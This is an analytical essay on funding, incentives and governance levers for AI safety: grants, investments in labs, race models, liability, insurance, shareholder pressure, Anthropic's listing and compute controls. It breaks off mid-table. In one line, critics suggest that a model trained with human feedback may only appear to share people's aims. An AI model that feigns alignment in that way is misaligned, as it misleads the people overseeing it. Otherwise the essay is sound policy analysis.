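Many safety grants rest on an idea that Bostrom named differential technological development in 2002. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives low-emission energy as an example. It says the approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival, and finds that both are sometimes possible.

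The idea can work even if nobody can stop a technology for good. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that the order in which people acquire capabilities would matter even if they eventually acquired every important one that technology allows. He suggests that if Europeans had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. For AI, he wants methods of ensuring safety to arrive before very powerful systems.

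Funders can misjudge which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. A funder who followed that advice would have paid for work that many people now consider the main danger. Nielsen also mentions missile shields, which protect a country from attack but may make it more willing to strike first. He wants independent people to regularly reassess judgements about which technologies reduce risk.

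### Whether a grant changes anything

A grant changes what gets done only if the work would not have happened anyway. If a safety project has an 80% chance of finding another funder, a grant that guarantees the work raises its chances by only 20 percentage points. The grant may also free up the other funder's money, and the rest of its effect then depends on what that funder supports instead.

Refusing to fund something has the same limitation. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Sandberg reports that private funders kept the research going, and that American states paid for some of it to keep scientists from moving abroad. He finds that bans tend to fail when the incentives to develop a technology are strong and many parties are involved, as with AI. Bans work better on technologies that, like AI, need large, visible infrastructure,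 but a foundation has no power over data centres.

Paying for safety is easier, because a project needs only one willing funder. Sandberg calls this the positive side of the unilateralist's curse. If five funders each have an independent 30% chance of recognising a valuable safety project, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one will support it. But a dangerous project is just as likely to get money if each funder has an independent 30% chance of wrongly supporting it.

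The largest known charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, according to figures collected on Manifund, a charitable funding platform. Its main AI fund lists another $240.6 million so far in 2026. Its public database leaves out some large grants, including $160 million to the organisation Resolution. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one research organisation from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, so its total overlaps with Coefficient Giving's. The leading developers have put less into joint funding. The AI Safety Fund, which they set up with philanthropists in late 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

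Developers spend far more on making AI more capable than grantmakers spend on making it safe. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 14 times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety the following year. The comparison is rough, since some of OpenAI's research concerned safety. A foundation will hardly slow a frontier developer by withholding a grant, but the same money could pay for a large share of the safety research done outside companies.

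### Backing safety-minded companies

Some funders worried about AI have put money into companies that build it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head joined OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped mainly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

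Critics say these investors helped to create another competitor. In 2023 one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought very powerful AI three to five months closer, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a close rival. The critic also expected any successful, careful company to oppose rules that would slow it substantially, because it must attract investors and staff. In 2026 Anthropic supported a slower pace, which counts against that prediction, although no law has yet tested it.

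Defenders reply that releasing a product months earlier does not bring more powerful AI forward by the same number of months. They say that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have continued its research, and politicians would have started paying attention to AI later. Nobody can check the estimate of three to five months.

Tallinn argues that Anthropic could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, and says that he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety. If he is right, his investment did little to speed Anthropic up and mainly changed who would profit from it. But he accepts that having investors known for their concern about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees, which would have contributed to its growth. He also concedes that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so his policy of spending the proceeds on safety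 works poorly if dangerous AI arrives soon.

Another potential investor turned Anthropic down, partly to avoid seeming to approve of its plans and partly because owning shares might bias his judgement. Both drawbacks of investing remain even if somebody else would have supplied the money. Whether the early investments backfired depends on how much they sped Anthropic up, and on whether it has been more careful than the companies that would otherwise have hired its researchers.

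### Safety research that improves products

Safety research can speed up AI development if it also makes products better. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted AI systems to learn goals that people could recognise but not easily write down.

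Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Critics argue that safety researchers helped start a commercial boom by developing the method, and that a model trained to please people may only appear to share their aims.

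Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it in 2023. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to the pace of AI development, because other techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought that researchers had to try basic methods before they could make progress on harder alignment problems.

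His defence is plausible, but it also limits the credit RLHF deserves. If companies would soon have adopted something similar, the early work gained safety researchers only a little time. A funder can reduce this kind of backfire by choosing research that companies have little commercial reason to do. A grant for such research is also more likely to make a difference, because companies are less likely to fund it themselves.

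### Rewards and penalties in a race

Governments and rival developers can also reward caution or penalise carelessness. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of a race to work out when such pressure is useful. Two developers compete for a prize, B, which takes W rounds of careful work to win. A developer that always skips precautions saves money and moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

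In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers share it, so each earns B/2W per round. Two careless ones finish sooner but may lose everything, so each earns an average of (1 − p)sB/2W. They would both do better by being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s.

However, a careless developer always beats a careful one and takes the whole prize. When both behaviours are equally common, a careful developer earns half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer earns the whole prize in one case and half in the other, at s times the speed, as long as it avoids disaster. Caution therefore pays better, and tends to spread, only if

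p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | What developers do | Effect of penalising carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skip precautions | Can reduce welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skip precautions | Can increase welfare |
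| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Take precautions | Little or none |

"Welfare" here means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when a disaster also harms other developers in the race, but they do not count harm to the rest of society. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the prize, including that harm in the formula would lower the first threshold from 33% to 3%. The warning about over-regulation therefore applies best to products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, and poorly to AI that could cause a catastrophe.

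*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties and rewards for AI developers. A careful developer can penalise a careless one, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, but this slows both of them. When the risk is low, penalties reduce welfare if they slow the careless developer a lot and the careful one only a little. Suppose a penalty cuts the careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful one's from 1 to 0.7. The careful developer now wins, so caution spreads even where both would earn more by going fast.

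Rewards, which speed up careful developers, don't have this drawback in the model. But they are usually less effective at reducing carelessness in the middle range, where it is a problem, because careful developers gain by accepting rewards without paying for anyone else's. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

Another option is to penalise only developers that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that choose whether to pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and one that refuses can go fast without penalty. Many careful developers also skip precautions when their rival won't pledge, so refusing doesn't give the rival an easy win. In the middle range of risk, pledges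 produce more caution than penalties alone, and nobody has to estimate the risk beforehand. But a careless developer can still refuse to pledge, which matters a great deal if its mistakes could harm everyone.

Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention to their own risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a game in which each chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, although the original model's threshold of 78% lies between those figures.

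Participants in the game were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, but the evidence for this was weaker. Both findings come from unplanned analyses, and the game was far simpler than running a company. If developers behave similarly, raising the cost of an accident will achieve less than assuring each developer that its rivals are being careful too.

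### Taxes and windfall clauses

A tax can make a developer pay for danger before anything goes wrong. If a project would cause an average of $100 million in harm to other people, a $100 million tax would stop the project unless it was worth more than that to the developer. A tax that fell as the danger fell would also encourage precautions. But danger is hard to measure, so a government might tax something easier to count, such as research compute, even though careful and careless projects both use it.

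Taxes can also protect established companies. Sandberg describes how heavy taxes and regulations, largely the result of lobbying by dairy producers, held back margarine in North America. An AI tax that large developers helped to design could similarly fall hardest on their smaller rivals.

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI more widely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it among proposals that could favour cooperation over racing. Critics object that the clause could make a race worse if the winning company's chief executive controlled the money. Winning would then give that executive a vast fund for favourite causes, while the clause would reduce what rival executives earned from any shares in the winner they held through their savings.

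In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would increase enmity, the amount a developer loses when a rival wins. With a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk of disaster from 40% to 50%. An independent body that distributed the money could avoid much of this problem, especially if the losers expected to benefit as much as the winner.

### Liability as a price on risk

Liability makes a developer pay after its product causes harm. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, a developer that expects to pay in full has reason to spend up to $10 million to remove it. Regulators don't have to estimate the danger in advance, and the developer, which probably knows its product best, has a reason to look for flaws.

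Liability works only for damage that the developer can afford. Suppose that a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, which gives it far too little reason to be careful. Liability can even backfire if it pushes risky work towards companies with few assets, which have less to lose.

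Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk when smaller accidents happen. Courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' compensation, when an accident suggested that the developer had also risked a disaster too large to pay for. For example, suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected cost of $100 million. It also has a 5% chance of causing a related accident that costs $20 million. Punitive damages of $2 billion for that accident would make the developer pay for the larger risk, because 5% of $2 billion is $100 million.

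*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that punitive damages have never had this purpose, and that such awards might violate the US constitution's guarantee of due process. The awards in the example are 100 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more will be acceptable. The paper adds that accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to identify, and that a jury's estimate would be a noisy guide for developers. Large penalties for warning signs would also give companies a reason to hide them.

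Safety also depends on which company has to pay for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for customers. It finds that a weak minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the second company. The paper models standards rather than liability, but making only the second company liable could have a similar effect.

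A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1, and makes a profit of 0.75. A law then requires the second company to bring the product up to 0.8. The first company can now add nothing and make a profit of 0.8, because the second has to supply all the safety. The product's safety then falls from 1 to 0.8. If the law also makes the first company add at least 0.5, safety returns to 1. In the full model, suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer than without regulation and leave both companies better off.

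### What insurance can cover

Governments can require developers to carry insurance, which ensures that some money is available for victims. Insurers can also charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the history of nuclear power to argue that insurers can act partly as regulators, because they have a reason to model risks and encourage safer designs. Trout does not think they can fully replace regulation. If premiums don't reflect a developer's behaviour, insurance can backfire by protecting the developer from the consequences of carelessness.

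According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), insurers must be able to assess a risk, and the losses must happen by chance, be largely independent of one another and have a limit. A flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of an insurer's customers at once, so the insurer could not rely on only a few making claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls threats to humanity's existence "obviously (commercially) uninsurable", since nobody would be left to pay or collect.

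Governments already take on some risks that private insurers won't fully cover, including terrorism and nuclear accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also by Trout, proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts and could spend the money on safety research. Unlike liability, the fee would be due before a catastrophe, so it would affect developers even if nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. But experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, so the government could set the fee too low to give developers enough reason to be careful, or so high that it would amount to a ban.

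## Pressure from investors and index funds

An investor who thinks a company's AI work is dangerous can sell the shares, or keep them and try to change the company. Economists call these options exit and voice. Voice includes voting at shareholder meetings, electing directors, putting forward proposals and talking to managers in private.

An index fund copies a stock-market index, such as the S&P 500 of large American companies, by holding every company in it in proportion to its size. If the fund sold one company because of its conduct, it would no longer track the index, so it can press the company to change only as a shareholder, such as by voting. *We Three Kings* (Griffin, 2019) reports that one of three fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock or State Street, is the largest shareholder in nine out of ten listed American companies. Together the three hold more than 20% of the average company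 in the S&P 500, according to *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*. The money belongs to their clients, but the managers generally cast the votes.

### Why selling shares changes so little

When an investor sells shares on a stock exchange, the buyer's money goes to the seller, not the company. The sale can affect the company only indirectly, by changing which shareholders vote or by lowering the share price. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) doubt that changing the voters helps, because people who sell over a social concern probably care more about it than the people who buy from them.

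A lower share price raises a company's cost of capital, the return that investors expect in exchange for funding it. The company then has less reason to start projects that would earn only slightly more than its old cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen compare a market in which nobody avoids any company with one in which some investors refuse to hold certain shares. The refusal raises the avoided companies' cost of capital, relative to everyone else's, by about

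M × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²).

M is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and V is the avoided companies' fraction of the stock market. γ is the fraction of all wealth owned by investors who refuse to hold those companies, and ρ is the correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and the others. If the two groups' shares rise and fall together, ρ is close to 1 and the last term is close to zero, because other investors can hold more of the avoided shares with little added risk.

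With M at 6%, V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93, Berk and van Binsbergen get an increase of 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of funding. The last row of the table applies the formula to AI, using an estimate from Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) that seven large companies exposed to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500. The other inputs in that row are invented.

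| Case | V | γ | ρ | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's main case | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Many more investors refuse | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| They avoid only companies that no socially conscious fund holds | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| A tenth of investors avoid the seven AI-exposed companies | 35% | 10% | 0.80 | 8.4 basis points |

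The formula assumes that the avoided shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If AI shares were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large, so the last figure would rise to about a third of a percentage point. A developer that expects large profits from its next model would be unlikely to cancel it over an effect that small. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible firms. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

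However, another study found that managers of polluting companies believed their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021, almost 600 times the main estimate in the table. Managers' beliefs matter because managers choose which projects to pursue. But they may have been reacting partly to other things, such as the prospect of climate laws.

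Refusing to buy new shares is more direct, because the company receives the money from their sale. Even then, Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to fund any project that looks profitable. They think socially minded investors achieve more by funding useful projects that nobody else would, or by buying shares and using the votes.

### Whether dearer capital makes developers more careless

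If selling shares did make capital much more expensive, it could backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) find that polluting companies pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while clean companies hardly change. In a 2023 draft, they measured greenhouse-gas emissions per dollar of revenue. To separate cause from effect, they looked at how each company responded after the rest of its industry did badly, since one company's emissions should not affect the returns of all the others. Emissions rose most at polluting companies with heavy debts.

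They attribute this to the higher cost of capital, which makes quick income more attractive. Cleaner production costs money now and pays off later, whereas an old, dirty plant brings in cash at once. The same could be true of precautions at an AI developer. Suppose a security improvement costs $100 million today and prevents $150 million of losses in five years. If the developer's cost of capital is 8%, that saving is worth $102 million today, so the improvement pays for itself. At 9%, it is worth $97 million, and the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

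But a bigger model also costs money now and pays off later. If a new data centre cost $100 million and returned $150 million in five years, the same increase in the cost of capital would make the developer cancel it too. More expensive capital could therefore slow the growth of capabilities and also reduce spending on safety.

The investors' aim also matters. Hartzmark and Shue say that avoiding polluting companies backfires for people who want those companies to become cleaner without producing less, but not for people who want dirty industries to shrink. Investors who want AI to advance more slowly are closer to the second group. Their strategy could still backfire if a developer that was short of money released models before testing them properly. This is most likely at a struggling company. It is less likely at Alphabet, Google's parent, which can pay for research from its profits, or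 at Anthropic, which had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. Nobody has measured how an AI developer's precautions change with its cost of capital, so the results on pollution are a reason for caution but can't be used to predict how AI developers would respond.

### When voting works better than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare the two options in a model where a company can spend d to prevent harm h to other people. Society gains from this spending if h is greater than d. Some shareholders care slightly about strangers and give their welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1 when they decide.

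Suppose prevention costs $100 million and avoids $300 million of harm, for a net gain of $200 million. A shareholder with one millionth of the company would lose $100. If she gives other people's welfare a weight of just 0.01, the gain counts for $2 million in her decision, so she votes for prevention. A founder with the same values and 10% of the company would lose $10 million and vote against it. In the model, small shareholders with many investments therefore have the best incentives, and if they hold most of the votes and care even a little about others, the company does what is best for society.

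In the model by Broccardo and colleagues, selling shares works less well than voting. As the share price falls, investors who care only about money buy more, so if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies change their behaviour. Some investors may also sell over a harm that would cost more to prevent than the damage it does. Selling is the better option if most shareholders are purely selfish, because they would win any vote. Broccardo and colleagues add that campaigns to sell can change people's values, an effect their model leaves out.

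The model assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm, which is the main disagreement about AI. A shareholder who cares deeply about other people but thinks AI is safe will vote against slowing down. The model also assumes that shareholder votes are binding. Voting fails completely if one person holds a majority of votes or if ordinary investors cannot buy shares in the company.

### The universal-owner argument

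Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders care about others, but another argument assumes only self-interest. An investor that holds nearly the whole market, known as a universal owner, loses money when one of its companies harms the rest. It should therefore press AI developers to be careful, if four conditions hold.

Investors have a financial reason to oppose unsafe development only if they bear some of the harm. Suppose that skipping a precaution adds $10 billion to a developer's value but costs other listed companies $30 billion. An investor who owns 5% of every company gains $0.5 billion and loses $1.5 billion, while an investor who owns 5% of the developer and nothing else only gains. A universal owner, which holds shares in every company, also has little reason to care which developer wins a race, so its "enmity", in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is close to zero.

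It must also know that the harm is likely enough to matter. Large investors are only beginning to study this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors. Its report, *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), notes that people working on AI governance have paid little attention to investors. *Financing Our Final Hour* calls the implications of global catastrophic risks for corporate governance "chronically understudied".

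Investor pressure works only if the owner has some way to change what the company does. The best example comes from the oil industry, where a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, put three new directors on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with the support of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* reports that Exxon then substantially reduced new investment in fossil-fuel projects, though it was too early to judge any lasting effect on emissions. Fund managers also exert pressure in private. In 2022 Vanguard held almost 2,000 meetings or other exchanges with companies, and BlackRock held almost 4,000. They publish few details, so outsiders cannot measure what these exchanges achieve.

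Finally, the law must allow the owner to act. Fund managers have a legal duty to serve their clients' financial interests. The same paper argues that this duty requires them to reduce risks to the economy as a whole, because their clients own so much of it.

### Why index funds may not press for caution

Universal owners also profit from AI. If the seven AI-exposed companies make up 35% of an index, and a slowdown cuts their value by 10% without affecting the others, the fund loses 3.5%. To make up for that loss financially, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of losing the whole portfolio in a catastrophe by about 3.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 6.5%. If a fund put the original chance at 1%, even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the loss. The calculation also leaves out harm to people that does not reduce the profits of listed companies.

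Fund managers have weaker incentives than their clients to increase the value of the clients' holdings. If a manager charges 0.05% a year, a decision that adds $1 billion to its clients' holdings brings in only $500,000 a year in extra fees, while a public fight with a large company takes staff time and may lose business. In testimony to the US Senate, Griffin (2022) described managers' control of votes on shares they do not own as "empty voting". Fund managers tend to side with a company's management in disputes. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* argues that managers' incentives discourage them from reducing catastrophic risks, even though their clients would benefit.

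Competition law is another obstacle. A universal owner may prefer its companies not to compete hard with one another, and some research has found higher prices in airlines and banking where the same large managers own several rivals. BlackRock has disputed some of these findings. Funds that asked competing AI developers to slow down together could also be suspected of trying to reduce competition, even if safety were their only motive. Asking each company separately for better testing would probably be less risky legally, but it would not assure any of them that its rivals were slowing down too.

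Investor pressure can also move dangerous work to private companies, where it is harder to see. When large oil companies sold their dirtiest assets to satisfy shareholders, privately owned companies such as Hilcorp Energy bought them and kept them running. Similarly, if a listed AI developer closed a risky project, its researchers could take it to a private company, and the fund that pressed for the closure would have no vote there.

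*How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026) argues that the power of index funds lacks legitimacy with both their own investors and the public, even when the funds use it well. It proposes that assemblies of randomly chosen investors decide, or at least recommend, how a fund votes on social and environmental questions. An assembly could spend time learning about AI risk, which few individual investors would do, but it could also conclude that AI development should speed up.

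### What shareholders have asked for

American shareholders have so far asked large technology companies mostly for information.

| Company and year | Subject of the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Report on its use of AI | More than 36% support |
| Apple, 2025 | Report on the ethics of acquiring and using data for AI | The best-supported proposal that year |
| Apple, 2026 | Report on energy strategy, including the effects of AI and data centres | Withdrawn before the meeting |
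| Alphabet, 2025 | Data on its human-rights checks | 4.5% of all votes, and an estimated 11.9% of independent ones |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of governments using its technology for surveillance | Backers did not expect it to pass |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data use in AI | About 10% support |
| Meta, 2026 | Plan to give every share one vote | About 26% support |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, 2027 | Reports on the return from AI spending | Filed in November 2026 |

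These proposals concerned privacy, surveillance, human rights, energy, money and voting rights. None was a request for a company to limit dangerous capabilities or slow down. Support for a report on data is weak evidence of how investors would vote on delaying a model, because a delay would cost far more and the danger it is meant to address is more disputed.

Apple's results come from *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026). Apple has no controlling founder, so its 36% is a better guide to what ordinary investors think than the totals at Alphabet or Meta. CNA attributes the gap between Alphabet's two figures for 2025 partly to the votes of insiders such as founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

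More than 40 investors backed the 2026 shareholder proposal at Alphabet. Together they managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, roughly 0.05% of the company. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, then announced that it would vote for the proposal against the wishes of Alphabet's management. The fund's support shows that a very large, diversified investor will oppose management over AI, though on surveillance rather than the risk of a catastrophe.

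The figures for Meta are preliminary results from MarketBeat (2026). Universal Asset Owners (2026) says an AI-governance proposal at Meta won about 27% of the vote, but MarketBeat gives that figure for a proposal on executive pay. The proposal to give every share one vote may matter more for AI safety than the one on data, because it would give other shareholders more influence on every issue. But Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes help defeat attempts to remove them.

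Shareholders can be right about a danger and still fail to make a company address it. Meta resisted activists' proposals on child safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company can survive a settlement and improve afterwards, but correction after the harm may come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe.

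Getting a proposal to a vote has also become harder. American companies used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, whether it would object if they left a proposal off the ballot. In November 2025 the SEC announced that it would stop answering most such requests for the 2026 season, so companies could exclude proposals without a staff review. Apple's ballot had six shareholder proposals in 2024, four in 2025 and one in 2026. The change probably contributed to this decline, but one group also withdrew its proposal after Apple agreed to improve some disclosures.

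Grogan-Fenn suggests that shareholders may go to court instead. Apple investors have already sued the company for allegedly misleading them about when Siri would gain new AI features. A listed developer that exaggerated its safety could face similar claims. That risk would give such developers a reason to describe their precautions accurately, or to promise less.

The 2027 proposals come from SOC Investment Group, an American shareholder-advocacy organisation. Its *Artificial Intelligence* mentions possible existential risks, but the proposals request reports only on whether AI spending is profitable. These reports could still affect the pace of development. If they showed poor returns, investors might demand less spending on data centres for reasons unrelated to safety, but high returns could attract more money.

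### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

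About $2 billion of the total went to the founders for their own shares. The other $105 billion or so, before fees, went to Anthropic, equal to about 80% of the cash and short-term investments it already had. The listing therefore gave it much more money for compute. SOC Investment Group had asked the banks to postpone the sale and urged pension funds to be cautious. Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a price above its target range, which fits Berk and van Binsbergen's expectation that other investors replace those who refuse to buy.

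Index funds add to this demand automatically. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate that they will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. That would be only about 2% of the company. Many index investors already owned part of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which each have stakes worth more than $100 billion.

Anthropic's five classes of shares give these new owners little control.

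| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

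A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. The founders own only about 10% of the company, but if four of them oppose a shareholder proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. The universal-owner argument therefore fails at its third step, because an index fund that wanted Anthropic to be more careful could not force it to be.

The same arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to be less careful. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares pressed for Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board, which had no duty to increase profits, dismissed him as chief executive in 2023. He was back within five days. Giving investors more power could backfire if most of them wanted faster growth.

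Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. The status allows directors to put caution ahead of profit, but they decide how much caution is enough.

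At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, and said the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". But voting rights can't remove all business pressure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, which is roughly a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic has enough cash to meet those payments during a short pause. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, and the savings of employees who hold shares would lose value.

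The decision therefore rests mainly with the founders and the trust. The founders' shares give them a financial reason to keep Anthropic growing, although they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will elect only about a third of its directors each year once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it would also slow shareholders who wanted a more careful board.

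OpenAI is still private, so most index funds can invest in it only through listed companies that own part of it. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, probably until 2027, after the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI does list, the rights attached to its shares will determine whether outside investors can influence its safety work or only fund its growth.

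## Regulating chips, data centres and training runs

Shareholders cannot force a founder-controlled company to slow down, but a government can limit the compute it uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. A few companies dominate the main steps of chip production. Officials can also measure compute, because the size of a training run is roughly

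number of chips × top speed of each × fraction of that speed achieved × length of the run.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) in five months. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips and the dates of a run could calculate its maximum size without seeing the model or its data.

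"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al.) argues that governments could use computing power to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence which systems get built and how fast, and to stop forbidden projects. Its 19 authors disagreed about which of the mechanisms it describes, if any, would be desirable.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Factories make chips by using lithography machines to project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The best AI chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, puts the price of a lithography machine at about $200 million. One of ASML's advanced machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier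 AI isn't impossible*, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, counted only three companies whose factories could make modern AI chips: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

| Stage | Main companies | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | License exports, or withhold parts and repairs |
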